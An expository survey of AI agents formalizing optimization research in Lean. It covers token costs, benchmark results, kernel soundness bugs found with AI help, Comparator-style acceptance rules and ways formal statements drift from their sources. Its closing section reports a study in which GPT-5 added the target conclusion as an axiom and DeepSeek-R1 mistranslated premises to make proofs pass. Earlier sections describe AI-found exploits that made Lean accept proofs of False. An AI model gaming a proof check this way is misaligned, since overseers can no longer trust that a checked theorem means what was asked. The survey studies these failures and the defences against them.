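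Much of the background theory came from the prebuilt library, called Foundation. The team had used M2F to formalize part of Bauschke and Combettes's *Convex Analysis and Monotone Operator Theory in Hilbert Spaces* for it, and had added theorems from Optlib. Optlib already had a proof for Nesterov's method with proximal steps, so FISTA may have been easier than a truly new algorithm. After a batch of papers, another agent looks for duplicate definitions that could move into Foundation. Two of the papers, for example, had each received their own version of the ε-enlargement, a relaxed form of a monotone operator. (The subdifferential of a convex function is one example of such an operator.)

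The token counts for the 20 papers add up to 2.2 billion, or about 111 million per paper and 20,000 per line of finished Lean. This total excludes the tokens used to build Foundation and to shorten the finished proofs. Page count is a poor predictor of token use. Beck and Teboulle's 20-page paper took 68 million tokens and Nesterov's five-page paper took 48 million. A 30-page paper by Abbas and Attouch took 275 million, more than three times as many as a 43-page paper by Adly and Attouch.

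The team then repeated its runs on three papers with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of GPT-5.6-Terra as the base model. For the proofs, both models started from the same formal statements, and each proved all 81 items.

| Paper | Items proved by each | GPT-5.6-Terra, tokens for proofs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tokens for proofs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moudafi and Oliny | 11 of 11 | 34 million | 44 million |
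| Abbas and Attouch | 38 of 38 | 215 million | 926 million |
| Baji and Cabot | 32 of 32 | 151 million | 394 million |

DeepSeek used 3.41 times as many tokens overall, although it needed fewer rounds of planning and proving on average and used 17.8% fewer tokens to write the statements. Its tokens are much cheaper, so it didn't necessarily cost more. Since both models proved everything, the comparison can't show which would prove more of a harder paper.

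### Research papers in days

Mathematicians now use similar loops on their own work, without the support of a research team. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists several results about partial differential equations that Armstrong and collaborators formalized in two to three weeks. Formalizing a 145-page paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of code. The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines.

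Armstrong's setup uses ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and a server with many processors. An orchestrating agent builds the dependency graph, has the key statements written and frozen, and assigns work to up to 12 other agents. Most of these run on a cheap model, which Armstrong estimates gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models fix the rest. For a well-known theorem, the agents first compare several published proofs and choose the one that looks easiest to formalize. Paper2Lean can't choose among proofs this way because it has to follow a given paper.

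The account lists an experienced user's successes but does not count abandoned attempts. In a slower case, described in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) asked Claude to formalize in Isabelle the main theorem of a financial mathematics paper. Traytel chose it partly because its proof was short. The work took three weeks of almost continuous running and more than 100,000 lines. Traytel had one subscription with tight usage limits, knew little about the subject, and mostly encouraged the model to keep going. Any of these differences, or the different proof assistant, could explain the longer time.

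Other tools involve the author more. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, describes a system that stops whenever a statement has more than one reading and asks the author which is right. It also lets the author decline any repair it proposes. ProofLoom gives that decision to a Judge and Paper2Lean gives it to a planner, although only the author knows for certain what a statement was meant to say.

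### Why single models scored so much lower

These results seem at first to conflict with those from CAM-Bench, where no single model solved 20% of the exercises in 32 attempts. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *AutoformBench* that accounts for most of the difference. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources in many fields of mathematics. Human experts wrote the formal statements, and the model has to prove them with access to the textbook's argument.

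On 230 of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% when it had to answer in a single response without running Lean, and 70.9% when it could edit files, run Lean and revise. The lower figure is close to the 3–6% that most single models reached on CAM-Bench with one attempt. The same model can therefore score low when limited to one response and still formalize whole papers when it can run Lean and revise.

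Being able to run Lean mattered far more than having the special search engine for Mathlib. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools, 44 without the search engine, and at most 4 without any way to run Lean.

The loop helps so much because these proofs need a lot of new theory. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, solved 281 of the 341 tasks with a limit of $200 per task. Definitions and lemmas that it added made up 94% of the proof code in its solutions, and proofs of the given statements made up the other 6%. With Lean available, a model can build and test these additions one lemma at a time, while a model that answers in one response has to write them all without testing any.

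Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the ability to build missing theory than on the field of mathematics. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer of the other models solved it, with a correlation of −0.84. This alone is weak evidence, since hard theorems tend to have long proofs for many reasons, but a second experiment also supports the conclusion. Removing the textbook's written proof hardly changed the results; Claude Opus 5, for example, solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it. The models apparently knew the mathematics, or could work it out, and had most trouble turning it into Lean.

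Running longer can also help. When a long job fills a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, the system summarizes the conversation and continues from the saved files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had solved 79 tasks by the end of its first window and 180 by the end of its runs. Repeating runs independently adds much less. Three complete runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 72 tasks solved 45 between them, one more than the best single run. Paper2Lean used 111 million tokens per paper, or about 4.5 million per item. That is roughly what GPT-5.4 used as an agent for each CAM-Bench exercise it solved, and several times what the single models used per attempted exercise.

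The models have also improved since the CAM-Bench scores of May 2026. On AutoformBench, Claude Opus 4.8, also from May, solved 150 tasks, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, solved 211 with the same tools and spending limit. Part of that gain may come from running Opus 5 at a higher level of reasoning effort.

A 100% completion rate on chosen papers is not comparable with a score on a fixed benchmark. M2F completed every proof in its two textbooks but only 71.5% of the CAM-Bench exercises. In the textbooks, it could follow written proofs and build each chapter on the previous ones, using definitions it had written itself. The CAM-Bench exercises were separate problems with a time limit.

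Even with a compiler and plenty of time, Raw Codex averaged only 2.8 out of 7 on whole algorithms in the ProofLoom comparison. It had to decide how to model the algorithm and state the theorem before proving it, whereas human experts make those decisions for AutoformBench.

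## What acceptance by Lean certifies

When Lean accepts a theorem, the theorem's conclusion follows from its hypotheses, given the definitions used in the statement and the axioms used in the proof. Acceptance does not establish that the formal statement is faithful to a source or that a written proof is correct.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Lorica (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026) that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. That is a fair description of the proof, but the kernel checks only that each definition is well formed, not that it is the right one.

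### From tactic script to proof term

The kernel never sees a tactic. Running a script produces a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's logical language, and the kernel checks that expression. For a short proof, an author can write the term directly:

```lean
theorem two_steps {E : Type*} (f : E → ℝ) (step : E → E)
    (descent : ∀ x, f (step x) ≤ f x) (x₀ : E) :
    f (step (step x₀)) ≤ f x₀ :=
  le_trans (descent (step x₀)) (descent x₀)
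```

The hypothesis `descent` means that one step of some method never raises $f$. The kernel treats it as a function that takes a point and returns a proof of the inequality at that point. So `descent x₀` proves `f (step x₀) ≤ f x₀`, and `descent (step x₀)` proves the same inequality one step later. The lemma `le_trans` chains two inequalities when the right side of the first is the left side of the second. The kernel works out what the whole expression proves and confirms that it matches the stated theorem. If the two arguments are swapped, those two sides differ and the kernel rejects the proof.

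Longer proofs are larger terms of the same kind. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check such expressions. Since the kernel examines only the finished term, the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the script. If a term comes from a bug in `nlinarith` or a lucky guess by a language model, the kernel still checks whether it proves the statement.

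`#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most theorems that use Mathlib depend on up to three standard ones: `propext` (two propositions that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (related elements are equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (which picks an element from any nonempty type). A `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma several files away. The check marks next to a theorem in the editor don't reveal a `sorry` in such a lemma, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

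An author can also declare new axioms, such as a hard result from an earlier paper. Rute (2025) estimates in a forum discussion that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof uses but not the theorem's hypotheses, so if an agent can't prove a step and adds it to the theorem as an assumption, the command still shows only the three standard axioms.

Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` turns off the kernel's check. Native evaluation also bypasses the kernel by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well. Since version 4.29, each such computation has its own axiom with `_native` in the name, which makes it easy to spot. Building the proof is another risk, because tactics can run arbitrary code, including code that tampers with compiled files.

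### Bugs in the kernel

Between July and September 2026, people using AI models found several ways to make the official kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this exploit required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The exploit didn't affect Comparator, which exports a finished proof and checks the copy separately.

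The next bug did, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to data types with a parameter that none of their fields use. The kernel dropped that parameter when it built an auxiliary type, so it never checked what the author had supplied for it.

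The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. nanoda did include the missing check, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both flaws.

*Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), both in the Lean Language Reference, list further bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three bugs in the table using the company's internal models.

| Bug in the official checker | Fixed in | What still rejected the false proof |
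|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in opaque definitions | 4.32.1 | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameters of nested types | 4.32.2 | Up-to-date nanoda (lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug) |
| Cached answers that depended on the order of earlier queries | 4.34.0 | nanoda |
| Failure to recognize some malformed propositions | 4.34.0 | Probably lean4lean (nanoda accepted the proof) |
| Overflow in the runtime's memory bookkeeping | 4.34.0 | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |

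Checking a proof with a second kernel clearly helps, but the kernels' failures aren't independent. lean4lean shared one bug with the official kernel because its author had ported that part from it, and nanoda shared another. Multiplying the two kernels' failure probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance that both fail.

Some errors lie outside the kernel's logic. In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to show check marks beside a nonsensical proof by exploiting a low-level function for slicing strings (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Version 4.34.0 fixed a memory error in that function and a mismatch between its logical definition and its compiled code.

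Lean's developers responded by verifying the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, which is slightly circular, but this matters only if the proof relies on a kernel bug. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

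A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong result. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to occur in both languages to make both checkers accept an invalid proof. The command `lake check --paranoid` now runs a finished development through the official kernel and the other four.

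None of this should worry someone whose agent writes ordinary tactic proofs. The 4.34.0 bugs, for example, all need deliberately constructed input. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The manual still classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, which seems a sensible default when rechecking takes so little effort. In November, people used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

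### Acceptance rules

"Checked in Lean" can mean anything from a file that compiles to a proof that several kernels have rechecked. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet tested that code systematically. Serious evaluations check a proof against a few rules before counting it.

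The rules for accepting a proof allow no `sorry` and no axioms beyond a fixed list, usually Lean's standard three. The first rule excludes unfinished proofs, including those that depend on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. The second excludes proofs that declare the hard part as an axiom or rely on native evaluation.

The statement and its definitions must also stay the same. Comparing the text of the theorem isn't enough. Suppose the task is to prove `HasRate gap`, defined as `∀ k, gap (k + 1) ≤ 1 / (k + 1)`, for the error of some algorithm. A submission could contain this:

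```lean
def HasRate (gap : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ k, gap (k + 1) ≤ gap (k + 1)

theorem rate (gap : ℕ → ℝ) : HasRate gap := fun k => le_refl _
```

The conclusion is still `HasRate gap`, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the definition now means only that each number is at most itself. Comparator catches this change. Its user writes a *challenge* file with the intended definitions and the theorem, using `sorry` in place of the proof. In the submitted *solution*, the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, must match those in the challenge.

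Finally, the judge rebuilds everything from source in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access, and checks the exported proof with the kernel again. This rules out doctored compiled files and theorems that a program added without a kernel check. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a second kernel is optional, so a report of a successful run should name the kernels used.

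Other tools use different acceptance criteria. SafeVerify, also listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. This restriction matters mainly for verified programs, where an infinite loop could otherwise pass as a solution.

All of these rules take the challenge file as correct. If its author wrote the wrong definition there, Comparator will faithfully enforce it.

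### AutoOPT's lemniscate method

The accelerated method in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* shows what Lean's check covers for a new result. The method is designed to make the gradient small, rather than the function value. AutoOPT found it by solving a numerical design problem, and a language model then guessed the general formulas and a convergence proof.

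The method combines gradient steps with coefficients that depend on $N$, the number of steps, which the user fixes in advance. The coefficients come from a decreasing sequence with $\rho_0=1$ and $\rho_{N+1}=0$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\rho_k(1-\rho_{k+1}^2)}{(\rho_k-\rho_{k+1})^2}=\Omega_N\qquad\text{for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } N.$$

This is possible for only one positive number $\Omega_N$. For $N=1$, the two equations reduce to $\Omega_1=(1+\rho_1)/(1-\rho_1)$ and $\Omega_1=1/\rho_1$, so $\rho_1=\sqrt2-1$ and $\Omega_1=\sqrt2+1$. The method is then a single gradient step of size $\sqrt2/L$.

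The main theorem, `LemniAcc.gradient_rate`, bounds the gradient at the last point after $N$ steps of the method. It holds for any convex $L$-smooth function with a minimizer $x^*$ on any complete real inner product space, any starting point $x_0$, and any whole number $N\ge1$. The squared length of the gradient is at most $L^2\|x_0-x^*\|^2/\Omega_N^2$, which is at most $\varpi^4L^2\|x_0-x^*\|^2/(N+1)^4$. Here $\varpi\approx2.622$ is the lemniscate constant, the ratio of the perimeter of a certain figure-eight curve to its diameter.

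With $L=1$ and a starting distance of 1, the first bound for $N=1$ is about 0.172. The function $x^2/2$ attains it exactly, since the step takes $x_0=1$ to $1-\sqrt2$. The second bound is 2.95, which is useless because smoothness alone bounds the squared gradient at the start by 1. By $N=7$ the two bounds are 0.0031 and 0.0115. Lean certifies both inequalities, but this doesn't show which one is worth quoting.

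The other nine public theorems cover these results:

- the inequality for smooth convex functions on which the proof relies
- the existence and uniqueness of the coefficients
- upper and lower bounds on $\Omega_N$
- the construction of the iterates
- two identities for the energy function
- a bound on the function value
- identities for the lemniscate functions
- a bound for the algorithm's continuous-time limit, a differential equation

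The last of these takes a solution of the differential equation as a hypothesis, so it doesn't establish that one exists.

The ten theorems don't include the claim that motivated the search, that no method of this type has a smaller worst-case constant. The evidence for this claim is numerical. A solver certified global optimality, up to its tolerances, for $N=1$ to 5 and found local optima for $N=6$ to 25. The equivalence between the method and its momentum form, another way of writing the same updates, has a written proof but not a Lean proof.

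The development's 22 files and 7,384 lines contain no `sorry`, and every public theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. Comparator rebuilt the project and rechecked the ten theorems in 109 seconds on a Mac and 155 seconds in a Linux sandbox.

Two details weaken the recheck a little. First, the challenge file imports the proof development, so the challenge and solution take their definitions from the same files, and comparing them can't expose a bad definition. Catching one depends on the human authors, who confirmed that the formal theorems express those in the paper. For AutoOPT's second method, they moved the statements into a separate layer without proofs. Second, the run used only the default kernel of Lean 4.32.0, which predates all the fixes in the table above. Nothing suggests that the proof exploits any of those bugs, but it would still be worth running it through the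 newer kernels.

### More than 100 guarantees in LongTails

*LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies Comparator on a larger scale. It reports more than 100 new optimization guarantees, all proved in Lean and checked by Comparator. AI agents search for the algorithms and write the proofs, but they work within a fixed description of the problem, called a Setup.

A Setup specifies the class of functions, the information given to the algorithm, the queries it can make (for gradients, for example) and the criterion for success. The agent supplies a budget, a maximum number of queries, and proves that some algorithm succeeds within it. In the paper's introductory example, the function is convex and $L$-smooth, the starting point is within distance $R$ of a minimizer, and the algorithm must find a point whose function value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The budget is $\sqrt{2LR^2/\varepsilon}$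 gradient queries, rounded up, which is 20 when $L=10$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

The order of the quantifiers matters in the formal statement, which requires one procedure for building algorithms that works for every admissible function. If the order were reversed, each function could have its own algorithm, and the theorem would be trivial because that algorithm could return the function's minimizer without querying any gradients.

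One new result concerns convex functions whose curvature can grow with the gradient, $\|\nabla^2f(x)\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla f(x)\|$. An earlier method that used only gradients had a term $L_1R$ in its bound, and LongTails reduces that term to $(L_1R)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $L_1R=1000$, the term falls from 1000 to 100.

Sharing Setups also reduces how much people have to read, because once someone has checked a Setup carefully, every later budget for it concerns the same problem. But an error in one Setup affects every result that uses it, so Tyurin and colleagues check the Setups by hand. As is usual in this field, the budgets count only queries and don't limit the computation between them.

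### Novelty and importance

Lean has no record of the literature, so it can check the proofs behind the claim of "more than 100 new results" but not whether the results are new. Comparator established that the guarantees hold. For novelty, Tyurin and colleagues had agents review each result and counted it only if they agreed that it was new. Finding an earlier paper that the review missed could lower the count without affecting any proof.

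A new bound may also be better only in some cases. One LongTails result, for algorithms that can only compare function values, improves the dependence on the dimension $n$ from quadratic to linear but worsens the dependence on the accuracy $\varepsilon$ from $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ to $\varepsilon^{-7/4}$. With both smoothness constants equal to 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the new bound is better only when $n$ is well above 100. The AutoOPT paper argues that correct new theorems are no longer scarce and that authors should leave the less interesting ones unpublished.

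Some mathematicians want more than a certificate that a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so an appeal to authority, because a mathematician comes to know a result by studying the argument. That is a good reason to keep reading proofs, but not to doubt the ones Lean has checked.

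### Assumptions and floating-point arithmetic

A checked guarantee applies only where its hypotheses hold, and users often can't confirm them. AutoOPT's method needs the value of $L$. If someone runs it for one step on $f(x)=5x^2$ from $x_0=1$, believing that $L=1$ when $L=10$, the step goes to about $-13.1$. The squared gradient there is roughly 17,000, while the formula with $L=1$ gives a bound of 0.172. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its hypotheses don't hold for this function with $L=1$.

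Even with the right $L$, software only approximates the theorem's real numbers. In single precision, neighboring numbers near 20,000,000 are 2 apart, so subtracting 0.5 from 20,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent would stay at that point forever if its next step there were 0.5, although the exact algorithm would keep moving. AutoOPT's coefficients are also approximate in practice because users compute them by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval.

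A theorem covers such errors only if its assumptions include them. Some LongTails Setups include errors in the gradient. One allows any estimate $g(x)$ with $\|g(x)-\nabla f(x)\|\le\alpha\|\nabla f(x)\|$ and gives a guarantee for every $\alpha<1$. The stalled step above is equivalent to a gradient estimate of zero, which requires $\alpha=1$, just outside that range. To apply the guarantee to a particular program, someone would still have to prove that its rounding errors stay within the limit.

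Such proofs have only recently become practical to attempt in Lean. Before version 4.33, Lean's floating-point type had no logical content, so little could be proved about it. The type now has a precise model, and Lean can prove, for example, that $0.1+0.2\ne0.3$ in floating-point arithmetic. The developers chose not to build a full floating-point library, so other projects would have to supply the error analysis that connects a convergence theorem to running code.

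## Checked theorems that differ from their source

If the challenge file mistranslates its source, a proof that passes Comparator is correct but proves the wrong theorem. This mistake is harder to find than a broken proof because every automatic check passes.

### Five ways to change a convergence theorem

Take the bound for gradient descent with step size $1/L$. For every convex $L$-smooth function $f$ with a minimizer $x^*$, and every $k\ge1$,

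$$f(x_k)-f(x^*)\le\frac{L\|x_0-x^*\|^2}{2k}.$$

Each change in the table gives a formal theorem that still has a complete proof.

| Kind of change | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | $f$ is also strongly convex | A theorem that no longer covers logistic regression |
| Weaker conclusion | For each $k$ there is a constant $C$ with $f(x_k)-f(x^*)\le C/k$ | Nothing, since this holds for every sequence |
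| Conclusion assumed | The one-step bound is a hypothesis | Only the telescoping sum |
| Changed definition | The step uses $\nabla f(x_{k+1})$ instead of $\nabla f(x_k)$ | A theorem about another algorithm |
| Contradictory assumptions | $f$ is strongly convex on the whole space and its gradient is bounded | Nothing, since no function qualifies |

The weaker conclusion comes from swapping two quantifiers. In a real $1/k$ rate, one constant $C$ has to work for every $k$. If $C$ may depend on $k$, the claim is true of any sequence of real numbers:

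```lean
theorem no_rate (gap : ℕ → ℝ) :
    ∀ k : ℕ, ∃ C : ℝ, gap (k + 1) ≤ C / (k + 1) := by
  intro k
  have h : (k : ℝ) + 1 ≠ 0 := by positivity
  exact ⟨gap (k + 1) * (k + 1), le_of_eq (mul_div_cancel_right₀ _ h).symm⟩
```

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows the same error in the extreme value theorem. A continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, meaning that there is one point $x$ with $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$. If the quantifiers are swapped, $x$ can depend on $y$, and the statement holds trivially with $x=y$.

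A single wrong index in a definition can change which algorithm a theorem is about. If the gradient descent update is written with the gradient at $x_{k+1}$ instead of $x_k$, it becomes $x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac1L\nabla f(x_{k+1})$. This is a proximal step on $f/L$, so the theorem is now about the proximal point method. That method satisfies the same bound as gradient descent, so a reader who compares only the final inequality with the textbook will see no difference. But on $f(x)=\frac12x^2$ with $L=1$, gradient descent reaches the minimizer in one step, while the proximal point method only halves $x$ at each step.

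Added assumptions are harder to judge, because papers leave conditions out and a good translator restores them. *Paper2Lean* describes one acceptable addition and one unacceptable one. The acceptable one was in a theorem by Moudafi and Oliny, where the system added the hypotheses that a solution exists and that $\|x_k-x_{k-1}\|$ tends to zero. The original theorem lists neither, but its proof begins by fixing a solution and later uses the second condition "by hypothesis", so the reviewers accepted both.

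The unacceptable case is the generated version of a theorem by Adly and Attouch about a continuous-time system with dry friction, which stops moving wherever the gradient's length is at most a constant $r$. They prove that the speed never increases and falls faster than $1/t$. In the proof, they derive that the velocity tends to zero and that a trajectory stays put once it stops. The generated theorem took both facts as hypotheses, and it allowed an arbitrary vector field where the paper constructs a specific one. Anyone applying the generated theorem would first have to prove much of the paper's argument.

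Models also tend to formalize a familiar theorem instead of the one they were given. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested models on competition problems with small edits. When the edit changed a number in a miniF2F problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro formalized the original problem in 77.2% of the outputs that clearly matched one version or the other. Changing a number can make a problem false, so some of these outputs may have been attempted corrections. Still, the same tendency would cause trouble in formalizing an optimization paper whose contribution is a slightly different step size or momentum term.

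### A vacuous theorem about strongly convex functions

Suppose $f$ is differentiable and $\mu$-strongly convex on all of $\mathbb R^n$, and $\|\nabla f(x)\|\le G$ everywhere. Strong convexity gives the first inequality below, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the gradient bound gives the second:

$$\mu\|x-y\|^2\le\langle\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y),x-y\rangle\le2G\|x-y\|.$$

So no two points of $\mathbb R^n$ are more than $2G/\mu$ apart, which is absurd.

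Each assumption is common in convergence proofs, and on a bounded set they are compatible. For example, $\frac12x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ satisfies both with $\mu=G=1$. A method that projects every iterate back onto a bounded set can therefore use both. If a translator drops the projection and replaces the set with the whole space, the theorem becomes vacuous. Here is the one-dimensional case with $\mu=G=1$, where `g` is the derivative:

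```lean
theorem too_good (f g : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℕ → ℝ)
    (strong : ∀ a b, (a - b) ^ 2 ≤ (g a - g b) * (a - b))
    (bounded : ∀ a, |g a| ≤ 1) (k : ℕ) : f (x k) ≤ -1000 := by
  linarith [strong 3 0, (abs_le.1 (bounded 3)).2, (abs_le.1 (bounded 0)).1]
```

The proof compares the points 3 and 0. Strong convexity requires $9\le3(g(3)-g(0))$, but the bound on `g` makes the right side at most 6. These two hypotheses contradict each other, so they imply any statement, including the theorem's conclusion about a function `f` and a sequence `x` that are unrelated to `g`.

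The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a very simple example of contradictory assumptions, a theorem about a prime number equal to 4. In real code the contradiction is usually harder to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports one in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. An early version of a problem described the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. No sequence can meet this condition, presumably because Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence.

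Applying the theorem to one example is enough to rule out a contradiction among its hypotheses. With $f(x)=\frac12x^2$, the hypothesis `strong` is easy to prove, but trying to prove `bounded` exposes the conflict. The instances that SITA generates for concrete problems also provide this check if their proofs are complete.

### Default values and the optimal value

Optimization papers write $f^*$ for the infimum of $f$, which is $-\infty$ if $f$ is unbounded below. The Lean counterpart is `⨅ x, f x`. For a real-valued $f$, this has to be a real number, so Mathlib sets it to 0 when $f$ is unbounded below.

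The claim that gradient descent reaches a point with $f(x_k)-f^*\le\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$ is false on paper for $f(x)=-x$, because $f^*=-\infty$. In Lean $f^*$ is 0, so gradient descent started at $x_0=-5$ with step size 1 reaches the "optimal value" after five steps and then goes below it. The formal claim is provable for every convex $L$-smooth function, but for those unbounded below it means only that the function value eventually falls to $\varepsilon$ or lower.

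The same default can also turn a true statement into a false one. For any $L$-smooth function, convex or not, gradient descent with step size $1/L$ satisfies

$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\le\frac{2L\,(f(x_0)-f^*)}{T}.$$

If $f^*=-\infty$, the right side is infinite and the inequality is trivially true. In Lean, however, the inequality fails for $f(x)=-x$ with $x_0=0$, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. This error is less dangerous because it blocks the proof until someone adds the hypothesis that $f$ is bounded below.

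Mathlib also defines the infimum of the empty set as 0, so an infeasible problem gets an optimal value of 0 instead of the conventional $+\infty$.

Division by zero causes a similar problem with the condition number $\kappa=L/\mu$. For strongly convex functions, gradient descent brings the squared distance to the minimizer below $\varepsilon$ after $\kappa\log(\|x_0-x^*\|^2/\varepsilon)$ steps. If a translator allows $\mu=0$ to include all convex functions, $\kappa$ is infinite on paper and the theorem gives no finite bound. In Lean, $\kappa$ is 0, so the bound is zero steps for every $\varepsilon>0$.

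The gradient also has a default value, which is zero wherever the function is not differentiable. If a theorem concludes that `gradient f x = 0` at the limit of an algorithm, that conclusion also holds at the kink of $|x|+2x$ at zero, which is not a stationary point because the function keeps decreasing to the left.

### Paper2Lean's faithfulness audit

*Paper2Lean* provides the best evidence on how often these errors occur in formalized optimization papers. After every proof was complete, four optimization experts with experience in large Lean projects compared the generated statements with the 20 source papers. Each expert reviewed five papers and then rechecked five that a colleague had reviewed, so every paper had two reviewers.

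They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. The other 21 were spread over seven papers, and Lean had accepted a complete proof of every one. (The counts for individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497, which would make the rate 95.2%. The project has 494 Lean files, so the total may be a count of files.)

By the individual counts, four papers had 21 of the 24 errors. In the worst case, the paper by Lorenz and Pock, only 18 of 24 items were faithful. Thirteen of the 20 papers (65%) had no errors. For someone who wants to rely on a whole formalized paper, that figure matters more than the 95.7%, though an error in a side remark matters less than one in the main theorem.

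One of the unfaithful items is a remark from the paper by Abbas and Attouch. They study a trajectory $x(t)$ in a Hilbert space that converges *weakly* to a point $x_\infty$, meaning that $\langle x(t),v\rangle$ tends to $\langle x_\infty,v\rangle$ for every fixed $v$. In infinite dimensions this is weaker than *strong* convergence, where the distance $\|x(t)-x_\infty\|$ tends to zero. For example, an infinite sequence of perpendicular unit vectors converges weakly to zero, but every vector in it is at distance 1 from zero.

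The remark says that the trajectory $x(t)$ converges strongly if the function $\Phi$ has the Kadec–Klee property. Under this property, a sequence $x_n$ that converges weakly to $x$ also converges strongly to $x$, provided that $\Phi(x_n)$ converges to $\Phi(x)$. Earlier results in the paper show that $x(t)$ converges weakly to $x_\infty$ and that $\Phi(x(t))$ converges to $\Phi(x_\infty)$, so the property applies along any sequence of times tending to infinity.

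The generated theorem takes the Kadec–Klee property as a hypothesis, and its conclusion is the Kadec–Klee property. With the details removed, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem kadec_klee (KadecKlee : Prop) : KadecKlee → KadecKlee := id
```

The proof is `id`, the identity function, which here takes a proof of the property and returns it unchanged. The trajectory doesn't appear in the theorem.

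The remark's wording helps explain how the mistake passed the system's semantic check. Its claim is a single clause that begins "By a similar argument" and refers back to earlier theorems, and most of the rest defines the property. The mistake was probably made before the proof stage. When the team separately graded statements from before that stage, exactly one of this paper's 38 failed with each of two base models.

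A crude filter that flags any theorem provable in one trivial step would have caught the theorem proved by `id`, because a result from a research paper shouldn't be that easy to prove. The dry-friction theorem would pass this filter because its proof was nontrivial.

### Changes that make a proof possible

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models mistranslate a problem to make it provable. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had several premises in English and a conclusion, and the model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and prove or refute the conclusion.

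GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 showed no evidence of systematic gaming when they wrote the translation and the proof together. Both usually reported failure when they had no proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. But when the models had to settle on a translation first and then prove the conclusion from it, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, most often the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first step in a way that made the proof easy.

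GPT-5's changes are easy to catch by comparing the two versions, as Comparator does. This method can't catch a bad translation in the first step, because there is no second version to compare it with. The tests used short logic puzzles and models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent changes a theorem during a run of several days.

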